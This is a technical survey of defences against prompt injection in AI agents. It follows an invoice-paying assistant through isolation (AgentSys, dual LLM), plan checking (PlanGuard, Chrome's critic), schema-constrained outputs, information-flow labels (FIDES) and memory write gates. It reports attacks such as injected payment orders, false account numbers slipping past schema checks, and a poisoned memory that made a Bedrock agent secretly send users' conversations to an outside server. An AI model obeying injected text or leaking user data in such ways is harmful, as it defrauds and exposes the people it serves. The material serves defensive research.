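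The same approach works for tool results. The accounts assistant could read an emailed invoice, note the amount and account number, and have the software delete the email from its context before the assistant moves on to the next supplier. This protects later payments, but instructions hidden in the email can still influence the assistant's first decision after reading it. If the payment tool is available at that moment, the assistant may make a fraudulent payment after a single reading.

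Some defences remove only the part of the text that looks responsible for a suspicious action. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) intervenes after a tool returns its result and before the agent acts. It saves the agent's state and reruns the next choice several times without carrying out the resulting actions, varying whether the user's request is included and whether the outside text is cleaned. If the proposed action seems to depend on the outside text, it deletes the instruction-like parts, keeps the facts the task needs, and has the agent choose again.

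In the main AgentDojo tests of this defence, which used three models, no attack succeeded, and the agents still completed 76.10% of users' tasks under attack. The defence raised false alarms in 2–5% of harmless cases. Unlike a classifier filter, it tests what the text does to the agent, so it can catch attacks that don't look like attacks. But a payment to any supplier legitimately depends on the invoice, and a cleaning step that preserves facts would presumably also preserve a false account number.

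### Isolation in AgentSys

Isolation splits the work between a privileged agent, which chooses actions and does not read raw untrusted text, and a quarantined agent, which reads that text but cannot choose the privileged agent's actions. In Wen and colleagues' system, AgentSys, the main agent is privileged and its workers are quarantined.

Suppose the accounts assistant runs on AgentSys and needs to read an invoice. When the main agent calls the email tool, it must specify in the same step which fields to return, such as the supplier's name, invoice number, amount and account number. Because it does this before receiving any result, nothing in the email can cause it to request more fields.

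The email tool runs as usual, but the software gives the tool's output to a new worker. The worker also receives the declared fields and a short record of earlier tool calls, but not the user's request or the main agent's history. It fills in the fields and returns them as JSON, or returns a standard error message if it can't.

The software checks that the returned object is valid JSON and appends it to the main agent's context. It then discards the worker's context, including the email. The accumulation rule still applies, but what accumulates is different. Leaving out the main agent's own reasoning, the rule is now

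cₖ = cₖ₋₁ ⊕ (aₖ, rₖ)

where aₖ is the tool call and rₖ is the worker's object, which replaces the raw result.

A worker can also call tools, for instance to open an attachment, and each call creates another worker. Before a worker uses a tool that changes something, such as one that sends an email or moves money, a validator decides whether to allow the call. The validator is a language model that receives the user's request, the record of earlier calls and the proposed call, but no raw tool output. When it refuses a call, another model, the sanitiser, deletes instruction-like passages from the tool result and the worker starts again. After a fixed number of attempts, the worker stops and reports an error.

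Wen and colleagues tested AgentSys on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, and then removed parts of it to see what each contributed.

| Version | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.54% | 48.27% | 30.66% |
| Validator and sanitiser, no isolation | 62.49% | 50.19% | 8.62% |
| Isolation alone | 56.10% | 52.61% | 2.19% |
| Isolation and validator | 57.66% | 52.53% | 1.54% |
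| Isolation, with every result sanitised | 50.85% | 53.16% | 0.18% |
| Complete AgentSys | 64.36% | 52.87% | 0.78% |

Isolation contributed most of the protection. Isolation alone cut attack success by about 93%, even though the workers could still call tools without any check. With the validator and sanitiser but no isolation, attacks succeeded about four times as often as with isolation alone.

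The effect on ordinary work is harder to judge. Wen and colleagues credit the shorter context for the complete system's slightly higher benign utility, but isolation alone lowered it by seven points. The validator and retries must have offset that loss, perhaps because workers sometimes take unnecessary actions even without an attack.

AgentSys's slight gain over the undefended agent also depends on how the results are averaged. The published figures weight AgentDojo's four settings equally, although the workspace setting has more than twice as many tasks as banking. Across all 97 tasks, the undefended agent completed 66 and AgentSys completed 64. It would be safer to say that AgentSys reduced the number of tasks GPT-4o-mini completed only slightly, if at all.

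AgentSys used 3.25 million tokens over the benchmark, about four times the undefended agent's 0.82 million. Wen and colleagues give no separate token counts for the reduced versions. Isolation alone should use fewer tokens than the complete system because it makes no calls to the validator or sanitiser.

### Newer models and adaptive attackers

The main results come from GPT-4o-mini, but Wen and colleagues also ran the complete system with five other models.

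| Model | Benign utility, undefended | Benign utility, AgentSys | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, AgentSys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.86% | 76.68% | 51.68% | 2.54% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84.75% | 74.87% | 3.79% | 0.28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 86.31% | 84.12% | 7.84% | 1.15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.49% | 72.68% | 36.90% | 4.08% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.15% | 26.40% | 14.11% | 3.45% |

AgentSys lowered attack success on every model, but only GPT-4o completed more ordinary tasks with it. On GPT-5.1, the newest of the five, it reduced attack success by 3.5 points and benign utility by almost ten. A company might reasonably accept that loss of utility for an agent that moves money, but not for one that only drafts documents. The comparison probably understates the benefit, since these attacks were fixed in advance and an adaptive attacker would presumably succeed more often against the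 undefended model.

Wen and colleagues ran adaptive tests with GPT-4o-mini only. Attack success against AgentSys rose from 0.78% in the static test to 1.43% with attacks they wrote by hand for this defence, and to 2.06% with an automated attacker that refined its text after each failure. The automated attacker succeeded in 10 of 144 banking cases (6.94%) and in less than 1% of cases in each of the other settings. These increases are small compared with those adaptive attackers achieved against the classifier filters. But they tested only one automated method, and the attackers who broke most of the twelve defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* had far more resources.

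The 6.94% figure is more relevant because banking is the setting closest to the accounts assistant. It may partly reflect how little information the validator has for spotting an attack in that setting. If the user has asked the agent to pay bills, a payment proposed by a hijacked worker can look like part of that task.

### What still gets through to the main agent

A worker that has read an injection may copy it into a text field it returns, such as the supplier's name, and the main agent will then read it as part of a tool result. Wen and colleagues regard these text fields as the main remaining route for attacks. The injection would stay in the main agent's context for the rest of the task, as it would in an undefended agent, and AgentSys doesn't run its validator on the main agent's own tool calls.

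The acceptance check doesn't narrow this route much, because it tests only whether the object is valid JSON, not whether it contains just the declared fields or whether the amount is a number. The main agent's declaration guides the worker, but no code enforces it. Restricting each field to a narrow type of value would close off much of this route.

The validator isn't fully isolated from untrusted text either, because its record of earlier calls includes their arguments, some of which a worker may have written after reading an attacker's text.

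Workers that have tools are themselves a risk. In the dual LLM pattern, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe and credit to Simon Willison, the quarantined model has no tools and can only process text. AgentSys gives its workers tools so they can handle multi-step tasks, and relies on the validator to catch misuse. The simpler dual LLM arrangement seems better for the accounts assistant, since reading an invoice never requires making a payment.

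A single worker may also read text from several untrusted sources at once. AgentSys creates a worker for each tool call, so if a search returns ten invoices, the same worker reads all ten, and an injection in a fraudulent one could change the account numbers it reports for the other nine suppliers. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a pattern that avoids this by giving each document to a separate model, so a malicious invoice can distort only its own entry.

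### Isolating the check instead of the agent

Some systems let the acting agent read everything but use a second, isolated component to check its actions. In *PlanGuard* (Gong and Deng, 2026), this component is a planner that sees only the user's instruction and the descriptions of the available tools. The planner lists the actions the task should require, including their arguments. The software then compares each action the acting agent proposes with this list.

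An action that matches the list exactly goes ahead, and one that uses an unlisted tool is blocked. If the tool is listed but the arguments differ, a language model decides whether the difference is harmless, as when a date is written another way.

Gong and Deng tested PlanGuard on InjecAgent, an older benchmark with 1,054 attack cases. They told the acting agent to obey any command it found in a tool result, so that the model's own resistance to injections wouldn't hide the effect of the defence. PlanGuard reduced the attack success rate from 72.8% to 0%. The exact comparison alone also achieved 0%, but blocked 27% of harmless actions in one half of the benchmark and 38% in the other. Adding the language model reduced these false alarms to about 1% and 3%.

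The 0% result is stronger evidence about attacks that need an unexpected tool than about attacks that change the details of an expected action. InjecAgent has 17 tools for the users' tasks and 62 for the attackers' goals, so an attack usually needs a tool that isn't on the planner's list. Gong and Deng ran no adaptive test. They correctly argue that an attacker can't influence the planner, because it never sees outside text. But the model that judges differing arguments also reads the acting agent's reasoning, and the acting agent has read the attacker's text.

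The PlanGuard paper also acknowledges that the method can't check details that come from outside the user's request. If the user says "Pay the bill in the email", the planner can establish that a payment is expected, but it can't determine the right account. The weekly invoice run has the same problem.

Google's agent in Chrome has a similar division. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, explains that the planning model reads web pages and is therefore open to prompt injection. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, checks every action before it takes effect and vetoes those that don't serve the user's goal. It receives only metadata about the proposed action, without any unfiltered web content. After repeated vetoes, the planning model can return control to the user. Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, confirms that the critic still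 worked this way in August 2026.

The published design keeps page content away from the critic, which vets actions, but not from the planning model, which chooses them. Parker claims only that a web page can't poison the critic directly. A page could still influence the critic through the metadata if the metadata includes text that the planning model wrote after reading the page. Neither post reports how many attacks the critic stops.

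Chrome also limits what the planning model reads. A gating function determines which websites are relevant to the task, and the browser can withhold content from all others, such as an advert embedded in a shop's page. The first version kept a single list of sites where the agent could both read and act. Gating reduces the number of third parties whose text can reach the model, but a customer review on the shop's own page would still get through because the shop is relevant to the task.

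### Tasks that depend on the untrusted text

Isolation works best when the privileged agent knows in advance what it needs from a document, as it does in most AgentDojo tasks. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) count only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks that require the agent to change its plan after seeing a result. Good scores on AgentDojo are therefore weak evidence of how well isolation works on more open-ended tasks.

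AgentDyn is a benchmark of 60 tasks, each of which requires the agent to replan and to follow at least one helpful instruction from outside text, such as a request to log in before paying. Defences that depend on an initial plan lost much of their utility on this benchmark. An isolated planner like PlanGuard's would probably struggle too, because it would have to list the actions before the agent had read the instructions that make them necessary.

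AgentSys is more flexible because the main agent chooses its next step after each result. The agent still has to declare its fields in advance, which is difficult when it doesn't know what a document contains. If a user asks it to do everything on a to-do list, it has to request the entries as text, which brings a stranger's sentences back into its context. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded most often on tasks of this kind. They note that defences which constrain an agent's actions need a clear specification of what the user wants, and this user hasn't given one.

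Isolation can also lose details that matter. An honest supplier might write that an invoice replaces last week's, or that the company should deduct a credit note. If the main agent requested only the amount and the account number, it would miss this and might pay twice. A "remarks" field could include such details, but it would also let in any text the fraudster put there. Missing details may account for some of GPT-5.1's lost utility, since a stronger model can make better use of a full document.

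### The invoice email

Isolation would work well against a fraudster's email containing an order for the accounts assistant to make an extra transfer. The worker that reads the email has no payment tool, if the company has set it up that way, and the main agent receives four fields instead of the email. The attack would succeed only if the order ended up in a text field and the main agent then followed it.

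The email that only states a false account number would get through. The worker would accurately report the number, as asked. The object would pass the JSON check, and the main agent would pay the invoice into the fraudster's account. PlanGuard would not catch this, because the plan includes a payment and PlanGuard has no independent record of the right account. Chrome's agent is designed to ask for the user's approval before a payment, but this helps only if the user notices that the number has changed.

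The company can avoid this by not asking for the account number. The main agent would request only the supplier's name, the invoice number and the amount. Ordinary software would then look up the account in the company's supplier records, which the fraudster can't edit. The software would also have to discard any field that the main agent hadn't requested. Honest suppliers who change banks would need another way to update their details, such as a phone call from an employee to a number already on file.

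## Validating the form of what is passed on

Isolation keeps the raw email away from the agent that makes payments, but the worker that reads the email still has to send a reply. In AgentSys, code checks only that this reply is valid JSON, so a sentence from the email can still reach the main agent inside a text field. Schema validation makes this harder by limiting which fields the reply may contain and which values each field may hold.

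### A schema for incoming email

Suppose the accounts assistant sorts its email before doing anything else. A quarantined agent reads each message and reports three things about it, and the privileged agent uses the report to decide what to do next. The developer could declare the report's form in JSON Schema, a common notation for this purpose:

```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "is_invoice": { "type": "boolean" },
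    "supplier":   { "type": "string",
                    "enum": ["Alder Paper", "Brook Freight", ..., "none of these"] },
    "urgency":    { "type": "integer", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 10 }
  },
  "required": ["is_invoice", "supplier", "urgency"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The full supplier list has eleven companies and a twelfth entry, "none of these". The last line of the schema rules out any field the schema doesn't name.

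Software can check a report at three levels of strictness.

| Check | What a report must contain | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| The message parses | Valid JSON | Any fields, with any text in them |
| The fields have the declared types | A true/false value, a piece of text and a whole number | A paragraph in the supplier field, or an urgency of 4,000,000 |
| The values come from a fixed list or range | One of the twelve entries, and an urgency from 0 to 10 | A wrong answer in the right form |

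OpenAI's developer guide *Structured Outputs* compares two settings. JSON mode guarantees only that the output is valid JSON. Structured Outputs also enforces the declared fields and types, and any ranges, text patterns (such as "eight digits") or lists of allowed values that the developer adds. If the developer declares the supplier field as plain text, a paragraph in that field is still valid.

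### Constrained output

A model asked to follow a schema won't always do so. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports that a version of GPT-4o trained to follow schemas matched complicated ones 93% of the time, and that a technique called constrained decoding raised the figure to 100%.

A model writes its output one token at a time and can normally choose any token in its vocabulary. With constrained decoding, the software first converts the schema into a grammar. After each token, it works out which tokens the grammar allows next and sets the probability of all others to zero. For example, when the model reaches the value of the urgency field, it can write a number but can't start a sentence.

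The restriction holds even if an injection has complete control of the quarantined agent. The attacker can choose among the permitted values but can't add a thirteenth entry to the supplier list. Software that checks the finished report and discards it if it fails gives the same protection, though the model may have to generate the report several times.

The output can fail to match the schema in two cases. The report may be incomplete if it reaches the output length limit. The model may also refuse the request, and OpenAI's software then returns the refusal as text outside the schema. The developer should replace both with a standard error message, because forwarding the refusal would give the privileged agent free text from a model that had just read the attacker's email.

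A constrained model also has to give an answer when none fits. OpenAI warns that the model may invent values if the input is unrelated to the schema, so the supplier list needs a "none of these" entry.

### Why the schema has to come first

If an agent writes the schema after reading the email, the attacker can influence it. If the agent copied an option from the email into the supplier list, the attacker's text would pass every later check.

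*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) describes a method in which a language model generates a specification of the expected data, their format and the logical constraints on their values when the agent decides to call a tool, before the result is read. A model then extracts only those data from the result. This protects the first call well, but on later calls, material the agent has read in earlier results could affect the specification. Developers can avoid this problem by writing every schema in advance, but they then have to anticipate every kind of message the agent will need.

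### The Dual LLM pattern

The idea of passing only checked values to the acting model goes back at least to *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023). In that design, ordinary software called the controller passes data between the privileged model and a quarantined model that has no tools.

Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The controller fetches the email and stores it in a variable, and the privileged model receives only the variable's name. The privileged model instructs the quarantined model to summarise the variable's contents. The controller stores the summary in a second variable and again gives the privileged model only the name. The privileged model then instructs the controller to display the second variable to the user.

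This works when the privileged model only has to move text around. It fails when the next step depends on what the text says, such as when the accounts assistant has to decide whether an email is an invoice. For such cases, Willison allowed one exception, in which the quarantined model sorts the text into a fixed set of categories and the controller checks that the answer is one of them before showing it to the privileged model.

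Willison called the whole solution "pretty bad", mainly because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. A single programming mistake that lets untrusted text through would also undo the protection.

### Type-directed privilege separation

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2026) turned Willison's exception into a general design in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*. The quarantined agent may return only integers, decimals, true/false values and choices from a list the developer has vetted, alone or combined in one message. Free text stays in variables the privileged agent can't read. Jacob and colleagues argue that none of the permitted types can carry an injected command, because a command needs some free text.

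They built three agents for tasks where the privileged agent has to act on what untrusted text says, and compared each with an undefended version.

The shopping agent follows 500 written instructions to buy products on WebShop, a simulated store. The attacks came from product reviews and were meant to stop the agent from buying the product it was looking for. In the defended version, a quarantined agent reads each review and returns two scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly the review supports the product and how relevant the review is. The privileged agent sees the median of each score and the number of reviews.

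The scheduling agent arranges meetings by email between 100 pairs of simulated people. Malicious correspondents try to obtain private details from the user's calendar. The defended version converts their emails into a list of proposed times, each from a fixed set of one-hour slots. A description of the meeting goes into a variable, which the software copies into the calendar entry without showing it to the privileged agent.

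The bug-fixing agent repairs software using bug reports that anyone can submit. Jacob and colleagues tested it on 180 cases from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real problems in open-source projects. The attacks tried to make the agent add an unrelated file. The defended version works in four steps:

1. A quarantined agent reads the report and explores the code. It returns a bug category from a list of 52, an estimate of the scope of the repair, and a list of suspicious code regions, with each file given as a number.
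2. A planner, which sees this message but not the report, writes three repair plans.
3. A quarantined judge, which has access to the report, compares the plans and returns only the number of the best one.
4. The privileged agent repairs a fresh copy of the code, using the chosen plan and the typed message.

The judge lets the report influence which plan the agent follows without any of the report's wording reaching the agent.

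| Agent | Model | Utility, undefended | Utility, defended | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0.0% |
| Scheduling | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0.0% |

These tests were static, but that matters less here than it did for the classifier filters, because even an adaptive attacker can't put a sentence into a score. The shopping result, however, covers only attacks in reviews. The privileged agent still reads the rest of the product page as text, including a description a seller may have written, so an injection there would reach it directly.

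### Which tasks lost utility

The shopping and scheduling agents lost nothing measurable. Their small gains, three instructions out of 500 and one pair out of 100, could easily be due to chance. The scheduling agent needs little from the email except the proposed times, which a list of time slots can express completely.

The shopping result is weaker evidence that scores can replace text. WebShop has no reviews of its own, so Jacob and colleagues generated them with GPT-4o. The benchmark scores a purchase by the product's attributes and price, so the agent could probably have earned the same score without learning anything from the reviews.

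The number of repaired bugs fell by about a third, from 123 to 81. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to the importance of natural language in real bug reports. The typed message can include where the fault probably is, but it has no field for what the program should have done, so the planner has to infer that from the code.

*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, describes a design in which the agent that reads the bug report can send the acting agent a free-text hint at each step. The software limits each hint to 100 characters, and a detector screens it for injections.

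Both groups used GPT-5.2 on bugs from SWE-bench Lite, but on different selections, so the fairest comparisons are between rows from the same study.

| Study | What the acting agent learns from the report | Bugs fixed | Attack success, static test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob and colleagues (180 cases) | The full text | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| Jacob and colleagues (180 cases) | Typed fields and a chosen plan | 45.0% | 0.0% |
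| Hu and colleagues (232 cases) | The full text | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| Hu and colleagues (232 cases) | Nothing | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Hu and colleagues (232 cases) | Hints of up to 100 characters | 62.5% | 0.0% |

The hints recovered all the lost utility, at about twice the running cost of the undefended agent. In an adaptive test, the attacker succeeded in 11 of the 232 cases, or 4.7%. Hu and colleagues reran those 11 cases five times each and the attack never succeeded again, so they attribute the successes to randomness in the model's output. Random successes are still a risk for software that accepts bug reports from anyone, since an attacker can submit more than one.

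Their design relies on the observation that attacks on the strongest models usually need long texts. This may be true of current models, but Hu and colleagues say it gives no formal guarantee. When they allowed longer hints, more bugs were fixed, but attacks also succeeded more often.

### How much a message can carry

The capacity of a field, measured in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different values it can hold. A true/false value carries one bit. The three fields in the accounts assistant's schema together carry

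log₂ 2 + log₂ 12 + log₂ 11 ≈ 1 + 3.58 + 3.46 ≈ 8 bits

because the urgency score has eleven possible values, from 0 to 10. A free-text field of 200 characters, each one of the 95 printable characters on an English keyboard, carries

200 × log₂ 95 ≈ 1,314 bits

or more than 160 times as much. English sentences use only a small part of that capacity, but there is ample room for an instruction.

A capacity of about eight bits allows only 2 × 12 × 11 = 264 possible messages, so the developer could test how the privileged agent responds to every one before deploying the agent, which would be impossible with a free-text field.

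Types alone don't guarantee low capacity. An integer without a range has no upper limit, and a list of 200 numbers between 0 and 94 can carry exactly as much as the free-text field. Jacob and colleagues therefore limit lists to a small maximum length, in case a model decodes a long list of permitted values back into an instruction. In their scheduling and bug-fixing agents, the quarantined agent chooses how many items to return, so something outside that agent has to fix the maximum in advance.

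The capacity of a single message can also understate the total. A 100-character hint in Twin Agent carries up to 657 bits, and the agent can receive a new hint at every step.

The harm a message can do depends on how the privileged agent uses it, so even a correct count of its bits wouldn't show whether it is safe. If the schema had a field called "approved" and the assistant paid every approved invoice, an attacker would need only one bit to steal money. An eight-digit account number carries less than 27 bits, which is enough to redirect a payment. A 1,300-bit summary may do no harm if it stays in a variable that only the user reads.

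Willison describes a version of the one-model-per-document pattern in which each model returns only true or false for whether its file is relevant, and the software then collects and sends the relevant files. An attacker who controls one file can get it included by making the model return "true". The damage is small because the software uses the answer only to decide whether to include that file, but the same answer would be dangerous if "true" caused the software to delete the whole folder.

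### Types as labels in FIDES

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built limited capacity into the security policy of the agent FIDES. FIDES labels every piece of data to record whether it is trusted and who may read it. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. Once the planner, which chooses the agent's actions, has read untrusted text, the policy blocks tools with serious consequences.

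To keep those tools available, FIDES stores untrusted results in variables, as in Willison's pattern. When the planner needs information from a variable, it can query an isolated model and specify the type of the answer. The answer's label then records its type as well as its origin. Costa and colleagues rank the types by how much information they can carry, from true/false values up through choices from a list to free text. A policy can then let an untrusted true/false value influence a consequential action while blocking untrusted text.

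In their example, a user asks the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The agent proceeds as follows:

1. It fetches the emails into a variable.
2. It asks the isolated model whether they contain a meeting request, and allows only true or false as the answer.
3. It reads that answer.
4. If the answer is true, it has the isolated model extract the details into another variable.
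5. It passes that variable to the calendar tool without reading it.

Costa and colleagues accept this because a single true/false value limits the influence of untrusted data to one bit and is unlikely to lead to a prompt injection. But the labels record only the type of data, not the total number of bits. Twenty true/false answers combined still have the true/false label, although they carry 20 bits. This is less worrying because the planner chooses the questions and the attacker can only influence the answers.

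In AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary planner and 21 against FIDES with its policy checks turned off. With the checks on, none succeeded, but the agent completed far fewer tasks.

| AgentDojo setting | Ordinary planner, no checks | Ordinary planner, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
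| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The checks reduced utility, and FIDES recovered part of the loss in every setting except travel, where the ordinary planner could already use most of the tools it needed. Stronger models use the variables better. In travel, switching to OpenAI's reasoning model o1 raised FIDES's utility from 41% to 68%.

These results don't measure how safe limited-capacity answers are. Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of the AgentDojo tests because most of the tasks didn't need it, so the zero comes from the variables and policies. The three case studies by Jacob and colleagues are better evidence on that question.

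### How free text gets back in

Many schemas include a text field, and the format around the field does little to make its contents safe. Cheng and Tsao tested this on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026). They took 649 email attacks that had succeeded against a single agent running GPT-5 mini and ran them against three defences.

| Defence | Attack success rate |
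|---|---|
| One agent, with emails converted to JSON | 14.18% |
| Separate reading and acting agents, with free-text summaries | 0.31% |
| Separate agents, with JSON summaries | 0.0% |

Requiring JSON helped much less than separating the agent that read email from the one that could send it. In the single-agent version, the model that had read the raw email could also send email, so there was no boundary for the format to protect. Separation worked well even with free-text summaries, probably because the reading agent usually rewrote the attacker's text into something less persuasive.

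The 0.0% result is less reliable than it looks. The JSON summary had free-text fields for the email body and action items, and injected content appeared in 63.7% of the summaries. The acting agent didn't follow the injected content it received, but nothing in the format prevented it from doing so. Cheng and Tsao ran no adaptive test. They also chose the 649 attacks because each had succeeded once. Some would presumably have failed on a second attempt even without a defence, so the reductions are probably somewhat overstated.

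OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* recommends passing only structured fields between steps, such as fixed lists of choices or fixed schemas. A fixed list leaves no room for free text, but a fixed schema still does if any of its fields accepts arbitrary text. The guide acknowledges that structured outputs and isolation greatly reduce the risk but do not eliminate it.

Developers also have ordinary reasons to loosen a schema. Willison quotes Ted Sanders of OpenAI, who gives three reasons why strict schemas aren't the default: the first request with each new schema is slow, some schemas use features that the strict setting doesn't support, and a confused model can get stuck repeating output that is technically valid. According to OpenAI's guide, fine-tuned models don't support number ranges, text patterns or limits on list length. A developer who moves to such a model may delete those constraints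 to clear the error. Ordinary code could still check them after the model has finished.

The guide also allows at most 1,000 listed choices per schema. A company with 3,000 suppliers can't list them all and might use a text field instead. The bug-fixing agent avoids a similar problem by having the quarantined agent return a file's number, which the software converts to a file name using a table made before the run. The accounts assistant could do the same with supplier numbers.

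A typed message can omit information the privileged agent needs, as it did in bug fixing, so developers sometimes loosen the schema. Adding a description field is the obvious repair, but it reopens the channel for injected instructions that the schema closed. Jacob and colleagues say that finding a workable schema for the bug-fixing agent took considerable testing, and they suggest that future research look for ways to automate the design.

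### Valid but false values

A schema can't establish that a value is true. The fraudster's eight-digit account number has the right type, matches the pattern, and would even pass a check against the bank's numbering rules, because the account exists.

An injection can also make the quarantined agent return a false value. Willison describes an assistant that sends a document to a client after the quarantined agent extracts the client's email address from untrusted text. An attacker who controls that text can make the quarantined agent return a different address, and the privileged agent will send the document there without having read the injection. In 2025 Willison added a note to his Dual LLM article saying that the paper introducing CaMeL, a later system, had identified a flaw in the pattern.

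Jacob and colleagues exclude misinformation from their definition of prompt injection and list it as a limitation of their method. For example, an attacker could still use misinformation to make the quarantined agent return irrelevant code regions, which would mislead the agent that repairs the bug.

The shopping agent has some protection because it combines many sources. One dishonest review can change its own score from 9 to 0, but the median of twenty reviews will barely move. Someone who writes half of the reviews can move the median a long way. An invoice usually comes from one sender, so the accounts assistant has no other sources to combine it with.

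### Checking form and checking authority

The same distinction applies to the call that makes the payment. The payment tool might require a supplier number, an amount and an account number. A form check confirms that all three are present and have the right type. An authorisation check must determine whether the company has agreed to pay this amount to this supplier at this account, which requires records outside the call.

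An article from O'Reilly, a technology publisher, describes how the two checks work together. The agent has to propose each consequential action as a typed call, because ordinary code can't reliably interpret a request written in prose. The code then compares the call's values with fixed rules. In the article's example, an agent may approve invoices only from registered vendors and only up to $50,000, and a person has to approve anything above $10,000. If the agent proposes approving a $1.2 million invoice, the code rejects the call regardless of why the agent proposed it.

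The article adds that a value extracted from an email should never be enough to authorise an action. If an email asks the company to pay an outstanding balance, the model can extract the amount, but the code should compare it with the balance in the company's own records. A spending limit alone wouldn't stop the fraudster, whose invoice is for the usual amount.

FIDES checks authority differently, by tracking where a decision came from. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to FIDES, describes a policy that allows a call only if the agent decided on it before reading untrusted text. The policy can also require particular arguments to be trusted. This second requirement matters more for the accounts assistant, because the user asked for the invoices to be paid, so the decision to pay is trusted even when the account number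 came from a stranger. The policies in the AgentDojo tests of FIDES did not check arguments, so the absence of successful attacks there is little evidence of protection against false account numbers.

A strict rule on arguments would also stop the assistant whenever an honest supplier sent new details. Kolluri and colleagues let the agent ask the user to endorse untrusted data, which relabels it as trusted. If an email contains a list of ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. On AgentDojo, their agent, which also takes the security policies into account when planning, needed up to 1.9 times fewer human interventions.

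Endorsement works well for a to-do list, because the user can read the tasks and recognise them. It is much riskier for an account number, because the user can't tell by looking whether it belongs to the supplier or a fraudster. Once the user endorses the fraudster's email, the false number becomes a trusted argument and the payment goes through. Looking up the account in the company's own records avoids this, provided that an email can't cause the assistant to change those records.

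## Checking what is written to memory

The accounts assistant keeps its own notes, separate from the company's supplier records. If it copied the fraudster's account number into those notes, that would be memory poisoning, where a false or harmful record gets into an agent's persistent memory. Write gates are meant to prevent this.

### From proposal to action

A poisoned record has to get through five steps before it does any harm:

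1. A model proposes a record, such as a note about a supplier's payment terms.
2. The write gate, if there is one, admits or rejects the record.
3. The software stores the admitted record.
4. In a later session, the software retrieves the record and adds it to the context window.
5. The agent acts on it.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, write the sequence as two equations:

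M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

M is the memory before the first session, and U is the user's input in that session, including any attached document. W produces the new records. In a later session with input U′, R retrieves records from the updated memory M′, and the model G writes its response y. The attacker's document is part of U but not of U′, yet it can still change y if W has copied something from it into M′. A write gate filters what W produces.

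In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) distinguish four ways a memory write can be proposed: a message tells the agent to save something, the developer has told the agent to save anything useful, the software summarises a full context window or a finished session, or the agent turns a completed task into a reusable procedure. They found that agents typically store the result without further checks.

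Dash and colleagues tested two agent platforms, OpenClaw and Hermes, with the same model. They first checked whether the attacker's record had reached memory, then whether it influenced a later session on a related subject. For plain false facts, without any command, multiplying the two rates gives the chance that the whole sequence works:

- OpenClaw: 8.33% × 5.93% ≈ 0.5%
- Hermes: 64.50% × 42.12% ≈ 27%

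Dash and colleagues attribute the difference to how freely each platform uses memory. Hermes saves more readily and loads its memory into every new session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent requests it. A developer can therefore reduce the risk a good deal by having the agent remember less, even before adding any gate.

Pulipaka and colleagues found that a memory manager retrieved poisoned records 90–98% of the time when the later request was about the same subject, and 3–18% of the time otherwise. A false account number for a supplier is therefore most likely to be retrieved when the assistant is about to pay that supplier.

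### A record that outlasts its session

Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much* (October 2025) demonstrates an attack on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built a travel assistant with the service's default memory settings. A user asked the assistant to read a web page containing a prompt injection, and its answer looked normal. When the session ended, a model included the page's instructions in its summary of the session. In later sessions, the service loaded that summary into the assistant's own instructions, and the assistant sent the user's conversations to an outside server without telling the user.

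Closing the session didn't help, because the harmful text was already in memory, where Bedrock can keep a summary for up to 365 days. Taking down the web page wouldn't have helped either. The text had also gained authority by moving from a web page into the agent's instructions. A bad record can also lead to more bad records. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes this feedback loop, in which stored records shape an agent's decisions, which in turn determine what it stores next.

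Unit 42 says the weakness is in language models generally, not in Bedrock. Unit 42 had left Amazon's optional filter, Guardrails, switched off. Amazon replied that turning on Guardrails with its prompt-attack policy gives effective protection.

That may be true of injected commands, but *SAFE-Mem* (2026) notes that memory poisoning usually plants a fact or a preference instead. Dash and colleagues tested four existing injection defences, not including Guardrails, on both kinds of text. The best, which uses a 70-billion-parameter model, detected 84.44% of attacks with recognisable signs of manipulation but only 42.50% of those that looked like legitimate content.

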